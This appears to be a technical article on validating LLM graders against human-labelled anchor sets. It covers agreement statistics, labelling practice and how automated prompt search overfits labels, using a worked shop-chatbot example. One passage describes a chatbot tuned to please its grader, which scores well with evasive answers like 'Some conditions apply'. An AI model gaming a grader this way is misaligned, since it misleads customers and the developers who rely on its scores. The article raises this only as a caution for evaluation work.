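# LLM graders calibrated against human-labelled anchor sets, and how prompt search overfits them

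## What LLM graders do and why they are checked against human labels

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that a developer has prompted to score the output of another AI system. Many researchers call it an "LLM judge". Graders now do work that people or simple checking programs used to do, such as marking exam essays, comparing two chatbots' replies or checking a summary against its source. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) describes automated evaluations, often with an LLM as the grader, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure AI capabilities.

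Exact-match programs, one alternative to LLM graders, cost almost nothing to run, but they reject correct answers that arrive in an unexpected form. Anthropic's engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes a program that penalised "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Human experts would not make that mistake, but they are slow and expensive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026) that their best LLM graders sometimes matched or beat non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison used only three people on each of two tasks.

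### What goes in and what comes out

A grader prompt always contains the task and the output to be graded. It usually also contains a rubric, which gives written criteria for each grade, and sometimes a reference answer that the developers consider correct. The model returns a verdict such as pass or fail, a number, or a preference between two outputs, often with written reasons.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used LLM graders, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro, to mark free-form essays from the Thai bar examination. Each prompt contained all four inputs: the question, the official answer, the candidate's answer and the Bar Council's grading criteria. The model had to return a tier from 1 to 8, a score from 0 to 10 and a paragraph of justification citing the decisive sections of the law. An extractor, either a program or a further prompt,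 can then pull such fields out of the text.

Grades depend heavily on the prompt's wording, even in a shorter prompt like the one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). Yeh, Dong and colleagues were studying how language models express confidence in words, and they used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to grade whether the models' answers were right. Their prompt first defines three grades. An answer is CORRECT if it "matches, implies or covers the correct answer" and INCORRECT if it does none of these. It is NOT_ATTEMPTED if it is empty or admits ignorance, though even a random guess counts as an attempt. The grader must ignore explanations and hedging, and must not apologise. The prompt then gives the question, the correct answer and the predicted answer, and asks for one letter, A, B or C, with no other text.

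Much of this prompt deals with the difference between a wrong answer and no answer, which an LLM grader can confuse. The three grades come from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark of short factual questions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, found that the grader marked too many wrong answers as "not attempted", and added counter-examples to the prompt. For instance, a reply that invents an excuse for not knowing now counts as incorrect. Agreement with human experts on this distinction rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. Both figures come from one model's outputs, so they are better evidence that wording can improve agreement than that the new prompt would work as well elsewhere.

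The word "covers" also leaves unclear how to grade a reply that gives conflicting answers. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the reply "Canberra or Sydney" arguably covers the correct answer. A grader prompt for the same kind of question in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) excludes such replies by not allowing a correct answer to come with a conflicting one. To find replies that are hard for a grader to judge, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) ran the same grader ten times on each reply, with the model's randomness turned up, and looked for replies that received different verdicts.

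### Early history

The practice took shape in 2023. In *G-Eval*, Liu et al. (2023) had GPT-4 reason step by step and then fill in a scoring form. Its scores for summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This was modest, but much higher than any earlier automatic method had achieved. Liu et al. also warned that such graders might favour text written by LLMs. Later that year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot replies with those of experts and the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

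### Kinds of grader

Zheng and colleagues also supplied much of the vocabulary still in use. In pairwise grading, the model sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well for detecting small differences in quality, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. The order of the two outputs can also affect the result. In a deliberately hard test with near-identical answers, GPT-4 kept the same preference only 65% of the time when the order was swapped. The usual remedy is to run the grader in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree.

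In single-output grading, the model sees one output and gives it a verdict or a score. Only this kind of grading can show whether an answer is good enough to send to a customer, since the better of two replies may still be bad. However, how high the scores are depends on the grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared two models that correlated equally well with human essay scores and found that their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

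Graders also differ in what they compare an output with. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factual-accuracy tests from Google DeepMind, uses both main kinds of grader. Its web-search test uses a reference-based grader, which receives the question, the response and one correct answer. Its image test uses a rubric-based grader. For each picture, people listed facts and marked some as essential. The grader checks whether the response includes the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list. One response about a Mexican locomotive named the right engine but dated the model to 1939, while the list gives 1949, so it earned credit for one of two essential facts and failed the contradiction check.

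A reference answer helps most when the grading model may not know the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

### Reporting scores and steering systems

Developers use graders in two ways. One is evaluation, where they report the scores, so an error by the graders makes a published number wrong. In the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that tests grounding, a model writes a long answer from a supplied document, and two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports all of the answer's claims. A model's score is the average share of its answers that the graders accept, after a check that each answer addresses the request. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%.

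The other use is to steer a system with the scores. In reinforcement learning, the score can serve as the reward, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and keep whichever prompt scores best. Anthropic describes a process like this for web search in its Claude.ai assistant. The team wrote test questions that call for a search and others that the model should answer from memory, then revised both the prompts and the tests over many rounds. Anthropic does not specify whether a model or ordinary code did the grading.

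*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) used an LLM grader's scores to improve the prompt of a system that answers students. The study first compared the grader with an expert on 100 answers, scored from 0 to 5. The grader gave exactly the expert's score in 55% of cases and came within one point in about 92%. A grader's errors matter more when its scores are used to improve a system, because the system will tend to produce more of whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

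### Why human labels are needed

In *Why Don't You Know?*, an LLM grader agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of short factual answers, depending on the type of question. But a result like this does not carry over to other tasks. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions from retrieved university policy. People and GPT-5.4 both scored its answers from 0 to 2, and the grader prompt already included three worked examples. On groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved text supports the answer, the average scores were close, at 1.632 from people and 1.667 from the grader. These averages hid much weaker agreement on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.400 for groundedness. It was 0.144 for correctness, where the grader also gave clearly higher scores.

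A high rate of correct verdicts can mislead in the same way. For the first version of the grounding test, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*) tried seven prompt templates on about 400 human-labelled answers. With one template, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 84% of them, but checking against the human labels showed that it also accepted 98% of the unsupported answers. Most answers in the set were supported, so a grader that approved everything would have been right at least as often. The template they chose for GPT-4o was right slightly less often, on 81% of answers, but accepted only 32% of the unsupported ones.

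Human labels contain mistakes too, and Dev and colleagues caution against treating them as infallible. They still advise developers to validate a grader against experts in the field before deploying it, and Anthropic gives similar advice.

### A running example

Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot. For each customer question, a search tool fetches a policy document, and the chatbot answers from it. An LLM grader receives the question, the document and the answer, and must return SUPPORTED if the document backs every claim in the answer and UNSUPPORTED otherwise. Say the policy allows customers to return unopened goods within 30 days, and the chatbot replies, "You can return your headphones within 30 days." A careful reader would mark this UNSUPPORTED because it omits the condition that the headphones be unopened, but a lenient grader may mark it SUPPORTED. Staff have labelled 200 such answers,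 150 as SUPPORTED and 50 as UNSUPPORTED, and these form the anchor set.

After labelling, the developers measure agreement, which is how closely the grader's verdicts match the labels. If agreement is poor, they change the grader prompt, either by hand or through prompt search, an automated loop that proposes prompts, scores them on labelled answers and keeps the best. They then use the chosen prompt to grade thousands of unlabelled answers. They have to monitor the grader after that, because the chatbot, the shop's policies and the model behind the grader can all change.

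The search step can overfit by choosing a prompt that fits peculiarities of the labelled answers instead of the general task. Suppose four of the 50 unsupported answers concern delivery fees and no supported answer does. Adding the rule "treat claims about delivery fees as unsupported" will improve the prompt's score on the anchor set, but the prompt will then reject correct statements about delivery fees in next month's answers.

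To guard against this, developers divide the anchor set into three parts that share no answers. In the example, 80 answers might form the tuning split. The developers or the search program may study these, copy some into the prompt as examples, and write new rules based on the grader's mistakes. Another 60 form the selection split, which is used only to choose among the finished candidate prompts. The last 60 form the audit split. The developers run the chosen prompt on these once, at the end, and report that result.

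The audit split is the easiest part for projects to skip. For the current grounding test, Cheng and colleagues compared combinations of model and prompt on 320 labelled answers, then published the winners' scores on those same 320. They call the set held out, and it may well have played no part in writing the prompts, but it decided which combination won. The margins were thin. Going by the published precision and recall, only 68 of the 320 answers were unsupported, and one more correct rejection would have moved Gemini 2.5 Pro with the older prompt from third place to first. With two prompts and a handful of models, this probably inflates the winning score only a little, but an automated search may try hundreds of candidates, which could inflate it more.

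The proxy is the score that someone is optimising, and the target is the quality that the score is meant to measure. During prompt search, the proxy is agreement on the labelled answers, and the target is agreement on answers the grader hasn't seen. If the shop later tunes its chatbot to please the grader, the proxy becomes the share of answers marked SUPPORTED, and the target becomes accurate help for customers. Even if the grader makes no mistakes, the chatbot can then score well without helping customers. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report, and is told that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports every word of that reply, but the reply evades the request. They added a separate check to catch such answers. The shop's grader has no such check, so it would pass "Some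 conditions apply" as an answer to every question about returns.

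## Building the anchor set and measuring agreement with it

Agreement with an anchor set predicts how well a grader will perform in use only if the answers in the set resemble the ones it will grade and the labels are sound. Many projects put too little work into the labels. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used LLM graders. In thirteen of them, no human expert checked the grader, and the median study had three experts.

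### Choosing which answers to label

The simplest way to build an anchor set is to draw answers at random from those the grader will grade, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends. A random sample has about the same mix of easy and hard answers as real traffic, so agreement on the sample directly estimates agreement in use.

Random draws work badly when failures are rare. If one in 100 of the shop chatbot's answers is unsupported, 200 random answers will include about two, which is too few to show whether the grader catches such failures. So the shop's staff looked for unsupported answers, for instance among those customers complained about. A more systematic version is stratified sampling, in which developers sort the answers into groups and label more from the groups they most need to learn about. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance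 Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin et al., 2026) proposes it as a way to check graders of search results with fewer human labels.

Rows for the anchor set can be grouped by how consistently the grader labels them. In *CompOrca* (2026), a grader judged five times whether each response in a training corpus complied with its request. People then labelled 150 rows with five "compliant" votes, 150 with five "non-compliant" votes and 150 with split votes. Only about 4% of the corpus had split votes. Because the sample's proportions differed from the corpus's, *CompOrca* had to weight each group by its share of the corpus. On the 300 unanimous rows, the grader agreed with people 92.0% of the time before weighting and 97.2% after.

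### Labelling with more than one person

When only one person labels each answer, nobody can tell that person's mistakes from the grader's. But every extra label on one answer takes time that could go to labelling another. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can spot sabotaged machine-learning research, had few qualified experts and chose to cover more items rather than collect more labels for each. *CheckerBench* (2026), which grades programs that look for software bugs, had three people label all 600 of its items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and another independently labelled 100 of them to measure how well people agree, a compromise that suits many projects.

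Labellers should commit to an answer before they see the grader's. In *RITE* (2026), groups of three people labelled 100 runs of AI shopping agents, and the interface locked their labels before it revealed the grader's verdicts and reasons. The majority label on whether the agent had solved its task matched the grader's verdict in 76 runs. After the reveal, participants agreed with 84% of those verdicts. Some of the grader's reasons may have been good, but people may also defer to a verdict they have already seen, so only the agreement measured before the reveal is an independent check.

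A majority vote can settle most disagreements among three labellers, while two labellers can discuss the answer or ask a third person to decide. Dropping the disputed answers is easier but makes the grader look better than it is. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), an economics study that used LLMs to classify news about pressure on the US central bank, compared the LLMs with human raters on articles where at least two of three raters agreed. It warns that this selects the easier cases and "mechanically" inflates accuracy.

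In the shop, a second employee labels all 200 answers, and the two employees discuss every mismatch. They find that some answers, like the one about the headphones, omitted a condition and that the first employee had labelled them SUPPORTED anyway. They change ten labels from SUPPORTED to UNSUPPORTED, so the anchor set now has 140 supported and 60 unsupported answers. The staff also add the rule about omitted conditions to the labelling guide.

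### Measuring agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts

The shop now runs its grader on the 200 answers and counts the four possible outcomes.

| | People: SUPPORTED | People: UNSUPPORTED | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: SUPPORTED | 126 | 18 | 144 |
| Grader: UNSUPPORTED | 14 | 42 | 56 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the grader's verdict matches the human label, here (126 + 42) / 200, or 84%. It doesn't account for how easy it is to match the labels. A grader that approved everything would score 70% on this set.

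Cohen's kappa corrects for that. People pass 70% of the answers and the grader passes 72%. If the two were unrelated, they would both pass an answer 0.70 × 0.72 = 50.4% of the time and both fail it 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% of the time, for a chance agreement of 58.8%. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.61. So the grader achieves 61% of the possible improvement over chance.

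Kappa still combines both kinds of error in one number. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, 126 of 140 or 0.90. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, 42 of 60 or 0.70. The grader therefore passes 30% of the unsupported answers, which is the most important figure in the table for a shop that worries about misleading its customers.

A grader's errors often run mostly in one direction. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) had two people check a grader's verdicts on individual facts in meeting summaries. When the two agreed with each other but not with the grader, the grader was too generous in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the quality being graded. The *RITE* grader was usually too strict when it disagreed with the majority, since people considered the run solved in 22 of those 24 cases. *CheckerBench* printed the full two-by-two table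 for each of its six comparisons, so readers can check for such patterns. In one comparison, the grader matched people on 89 of 100 items but gave a negative verdict to only 30 of the 37 that people had marked negative.

A grader's errors can also depend on features such as an answer's length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the grader's underlying score as a multiple of the human score plus an effect for each feature. It fits the model to a small set of human labels and tests whether each effect differs from zero. A positive effect for length would mean the grader gives long answers more credit than people do.

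### When failures are rare

Percent agreement is least informative when almost every item deserves the same verdict. In one validation sample from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader agreed with the researchers on whether a description was faithful in 102 of 105 cases. It had called every description faithful, including the three they had judged unfaithful. Its kappa would be 0, because a grader that always gives the same verdict agrees with the labels only as often as chance predicts.

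*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It used LLMs to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The LLMs agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, while a panel of five people agreed with it on 93.4%. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 94.5%. The LLMs found between 9% and 20% of the faulty pairs, and a single person found 47%.

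Kappa can also be hard to interpret when one label is rare, because chance agreement is then high and a few mismatches lower kappa a lot. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human labellers answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Their kappa was 0.411, but Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846 on the same answers. A developer could honestly report either number and give readers quite different impressions. The two error rates and the raw counts behind them are harder to misread.

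When failures are rare, most of the grader's flags are also false alarms, even if it works as well as it did on the anchor set. Suppose the shop's grader sees 10,000 live answers, of which 100 are unsupported. With a specificity of 0.70, it flags 70 of those. With a sensitivity of 0.90, it also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 70 of its 1,060 flags, or 6.6%, are real failures, compared with 42 of 56 on the anchor set. Yet agreement rises from 84% to about 90%, because the grader is more accurate on good answers, which make up 99% of the live ones.

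MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, had this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 graders, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as flattery or false claims. The team ran all of them on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The graders raised 4,002 flags, and the team's check confirmed only 24 (0.6%). Nobody checked the cases that the graders passed. If all of those passes were right, the graders were correct about 92% of the time, with a kappa of roughly 0.01.

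The team chose a model for each grader and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear failures counted. Most graders also had to judge a case several times and flagged it only if every run failed it. After these changes there were 88 flags, of which 43 were real. That was more real failures than before, which suggests the old graders had missed some, though the earlier check may instead have dismissed some genuine failures, because it relied partly on fixed rules while the later one was fully manual.

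Making graders more lenient could also make them miss serious failures. To check for this, the team assembled 570 blatant failures, 12 to 79 for each grader. LLMs generated the candidates, and people reviewed every case the team kept. The final graders caught all 570, but because these failures were blatant, the result is only weak evidence that the graders would catch subtler ones. The team also refined the graders on the same 2,482 cases it used for the reported results, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

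### Measuring agreement on scores

When a grader gives scores instead of verdicts, percent agreement treats a near miss like a large one. Weighted kappa gives larger mismatches more weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa usually weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used this weighting for a grader that scored the structure of proposed laws. The grader came within one level of the experts' combined score on 98.5% of 135 examples, and weighted kappa was 0.84. Weighted kappa is a fair summary of agreement if neighbouring scores mean nearly the same thing. But if developers release only answers that score 4 or more, a grader that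 confuses 3 with 4 can have a high weighted kappa and still make many wrong decisions.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's score and the human score. It is easy to understand because it is in the same units as the scores, but it doesn't show whether the grader is too harsh or too lenient. It can also be low for a grader that gives everything the same middling score, if most human scores lie near the middle.

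A correlation shows whether the grader's scores rise and fall with people's. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. Suppose people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the grader scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both correlations are 1, even though the grader is a full point too low each time. A constant offset like this doesn't change how systems rank, but it can change which answers reach a pass mark.

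Correlation also depends on how varied the items are. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had graders score whether two database records described the same thing. Over all 102 pairs, Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.920 with human scores and a mean absolute error of 0.23. But among the pairs that did match, the graders' correlations with human scores were only 0.228 to 0.412 under prompts that revealed the correct label. People gave these pairs 9.8 on average, so there was little variation for the graders to reproduce. A low correlation in such a group may come from the narrow range of scores as well as from bad grading.

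Cohen's kappa and its weighted form compare two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters and allows missing labels. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, used alpha for groups of more than two raters. Like kappa, alpha can be low when one label is rare, even if raters usually agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) collected new human labels for a range of social science studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though people agreed more than 85% of the time.

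### How many labels are enough

Any figure from an anchor set is an estimate. For an agreement rate p on n randomly drawn answers, the usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. At 84% agreement, this is about 5 percentage points for 200 answers and 9 points for the 60 in the shop's audit split. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many labelled answers.

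Specificity is even less certain, because it depends only on the unsupported answers. With 60 of them, the margin is about 12 points. If the audit split has the same mix, it contains only 18, and the margin grows to 21 points. A grader with a measured specificity of 0.70 could then be catching anywhere from half to nine in ten of the unsupported answers.

The formula is inaccurate for very small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals work better. If a grader gets 12 of 15 answers right, it scores 80%, but the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. MagicSchool's graders caught every blatant failure, but Rohlfs and colleagues give a lower bound of 73.5% for a grader with only 12 test cases and 95.4% for one with 79.

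Kappa should be reported with an interval too. With 200 answers, the shop's kappa of 0.61 has an interval from about 0.49 to 0.73. *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, reports a similar kappa of 0.63 from 869 human labels, with a narrower interval from 0.57 to 0.69. Its grader agreed with people 82.6% of the time. The labellers could see the evidence the grader had cited, which may have raised both the kappa and the percentage.

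### The human ceiling

Whether 0.61 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. If two experts reach only 0.60, a grader is unlikely to agree much better with either of them, so researchers often call human agreement the ceiling.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions from Scale AI, measured both how well experts agreed with each other and how well LLM graders agreed with them. Two experts and three LLM graders read answers to 101 tasks and decided whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric. Kappa between the two experts was 0.589. Average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers concluded that the first two graders were on a par with an expert and chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. On macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and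 "not met", the experts scored slightly higher than these two graders, at 0.813 against 0.802 and 0.801. The differences on both measures are too small to show whether the experts or these two graders are better.

A grader can exceed the ceiling without being better than people. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that its grader correlated better with people than people did with each other. The paper suggests this is because it compared the grader with the average of three human scores, in which individual errors partly cancel out, but compared people with one another one score at a time. A fair comparison would also compare each person with the average of the others.

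A grader can also easily match human agreement when that agreement is low. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had two human raters, one a non-expert, label 90 items, and kappa between them was only 0.17. The LLM grader agreed with the expert slightly better than the non-expert did, but with agreement this low, the result is stronger evidence about the task than about the grader. Even when human agreement is higher, a grader can match it and still often miss the labels experts agree on. For the hardest question in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa was 0.52 between grader and expert and 0.54 between experts. On the responses where both experts chose the same one of four labels, however, the grader chose that label only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four labels into two.

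### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison between LLM graders and people into a statistical test. At least three people label the same sample of answers, and the test then follows five steps.

1. Leave out one person, A. For each answer, score the grader by the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict, and score A in the same way. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores.
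2. Find the share of answers on which the grader did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's share, because human labels cost more. Use a t-test to check whether the grader's share is significantly higher than what remains. If it is, the grader beats A.
4. Repeat this for each person. Then correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false wins among all the wins to 5%.
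5. Work out the proportion of people whom the grader beats. The grader passes if it is at least half.

Suppose that on 100 answers the grader is closer to the others 8 times, A is closer 12 times and they tie 80 times. Ties count for both, so the grader's share is 0.88 and A's is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the grader's share has to exceed 0.72, and it is well above that. With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and the grader's lead of 0.06 is too small to be significant on 100 answers.

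The result therefore depends on the allowance, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most. In the example, the grader would beat A if A were an expert but not if A were a crowd worker, even with the same labels. So a grader that passes the test is a reasonable substitute at its price, but it may still be less accurate than the people it replaces.

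Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. But for images of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who tests only the overall result could miss this weakness.

Rare labels can distort this test as well. On a dataset of rated summaries, Mistral 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with people's ratings, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral 7B did at least as well as a randomly chosen person on 62% of items, and GPT-4o did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced labels and suggest a modified test for such data. They advise labelling 50 to 100 items, though most datasets needed 100 to 150 with the strictest allowance.

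### When labellers share few answers

The alternative annotator test assumes that the same people label every answer. This is seldom true of large projects, because crowd workers come and go and specialists have little time. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of specialists at IBM, where few people can assess code in old languages such as COBOL.

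*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs at least three human labels per answer but doesn't depend on who gave them. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the answers, picks some of the human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. Then it swaps one human label per answer for the grader's and calculates alpha again. By default, the swap may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 among people may fall to 0.56. The grader passes if the increase stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the draws.

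Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Of 201 model-dataset pairs, 71 passed with one standard prompting method and 95 (47.3%) passed with the best of five methods for each pair, though choosing the best of several attempts probably overstates the graders' performance. About 100 answers were often enough for the test. They recommend it only where alpha among people is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for a grader to preserve.

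Agreement between two labellers is harder to measure when most answers have only one label, because only the answers that both have labelled show how well they agree. The share of answers with both labels is called the overlap. With 5% overlap, the two labellers would share ten of the shop's 200 answers. If they agreed on eight, their true agreement rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%, a range too wide to give a useful ceiling for the grader.

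An AI-written summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) in SnipVote's news digest gives error rates for low overlap. At 5% overlap, validation led to the wrong decision about deploying a grader 25% of the time. It also picked the wrong grader as the best of ten 65% of the time, compared with 90% for a random guess. The recommended overlap is about 25%, or 50 shared answers in the shop's case, unless the grader is borderline. Choosing the shared answers from the most informative groups, instead of at random, can halve the number of good graders that developers wrongly reject. The summary is a weak source for such precise numbers, but their direction agrees with the arithmetic above.

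### Answers on which competent people differ

Some disagreements remain after careful discussion. Suppose a customer writes that their headphones are still sealed, and the chatbot replies, "You can return them within 30 days." One employee marks this UNSUPPORTED because the policy doesn't promise it to everyone, while the other marks it SUPPORTED because it is true for this customer. They disagree because the labelling guide doesn't specify whether to judge the sentence alone or together with the customer's message.

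*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. If labellers have to choose one verdict for such an item, the majority label can be close to random, and a grader that gives the other verdict counts as wrong. The shop can settle the sealed headphones case with a new rule. Where no rule seems right, it can let labellers mark every verdict they would accept and count the grader as correct if it gives any of those.

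Labellers and graders also need an option to mark the evidence as insufficient. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), which had LLMs diagnose why pupils struggled in maths tutoring, warns that models may offer a diagnosis without evidence for it. Where trained experts agree only modestly, it recommends treating neither the human nor the LLM verdicts as the truth and adjudicating them before anyone acts on them.

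Developers can find many of the difficult answers before paying for extra labels by running two LLM graders over the unlabelled answers and checking where they disagree. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where two LLM graders disagreed, but in only about 3% of the cases where the graders agreed. A third or fourth person would therefore be most useful on the answers where the graders disagree, though this method would miss mistakes that both graders share.

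When labellers who disagree belong to different groups, such as customers and lawyers, a majority vote hides the smaller group's view. Omar and colleagues note that a grader can pass their test while disagreeing with a minority of labellers. If the grader has to reflect each group, they suggest running the test separately within each one, which requires at least three labels per answer from every group.

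## How a program searches for a better grader prompt

Developers who tune a grader by hand read its mistakes, change the prompt and check whether agreement has improved. Prompt search automates this. Its aim is to find the prompt p* that agrees best with the labels in a set D:

p* = argmax over p of A(p; D)

A is the agreement measure, such as percent agreement or kappa, and "argmax" means the prompt that gives A its largest value. No formula yields the best wording, because you can only find out how good a prompt is by running it. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prompt-search system from LinkedIn, therefore adds a limit on the number of full evaluations.

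The choice of A matters because the search will exploit its weaknesses. Kappa can only be calculated over a whole set of answers, so programs that score answers one at a time often maximise accuracy instead. In one of LinkedIn's tests, TextGrad, which revises prompts using a model's written criticism, reached an accuracy of about 0.87 by its own measurement, but the finished prompt had a kappa of −0.057, slightly worse than chance.

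### The basic loop

Most methods are variations on the same loop:

1. Run the grader with the current prompt on some answers from the tuning split.
2. Collect the answers on which its verdicts differ from the labels.
3. Show these disagreements to a language model, along with the current prompt, and ask it for one or more edited prompts.
4. Score each edited prompt on the selection split.
5. Keep an edited prompt if it scores higher than the current one, and otherwise discard it.
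6. Repeat until the budget runs out or the score stops rising.

In the shop example, the grader might pass the answer "You can return your headphones within 30 days", which the staff labelled UNSUPPORTED. The model that writes the edits receives this mismatch and proposes a new rule: "Fail any answer that omits a condition in the policy." If the grader then gets 52 of the 60 selection answers right, up from 50, the program keeps the rule.

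The labels influence the prompt at two steps. In step 3, a model reads labelled answers and can write rules that fit only those answers. In step 4, the program gets only a score, but it acts on every score, so a long search can fit the selection split too. Some methods also copy labelled answers into the prompt as examples.

### Rewriting the criteria

AutoCalibrate, an early method for graders, changes only the scoring criteria. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a handful of labelled examples and infers the criteria the experts seem to have used. The program repeats this with different random examples to get varied drafts. For news summaries, the published settings give 60 drafts for each quality, such as fluency. The program then measures how well the grades from each draft correlate with the experts' scores and keeps the best few. GPT-4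 revises these after seeing examples where their grades differed strongly from the experts' scores, and the program picks the best of all the drafts and revisions.

On NewsRoom, a dataset of news summaries, AutoCalibrate raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.578 to 0.638. Without the revision step it reached 0.614, so more than half of the gain came from writing many drafts and keeping the best. Because the starting prompt had no criteria, the gain is a poor guide to how AutoCalibrate would compare with a careful handwritten rubric. AutoCalibrate uses the same labels to write the drafts, filter them and choose the best one. Liu and colleagues describe no separate audit split, so some of the improvement may come from overfitting.

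Later methods separate these uses. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used 100 labelled essays for tuning and another 100 for selection. In each of ten rounds, the model grades ten tuning essays, reads its scores and reasons next to the human scores, and writes a new rubric. The program keeps the new rubric only if weighted kappa rises on the selection essays.

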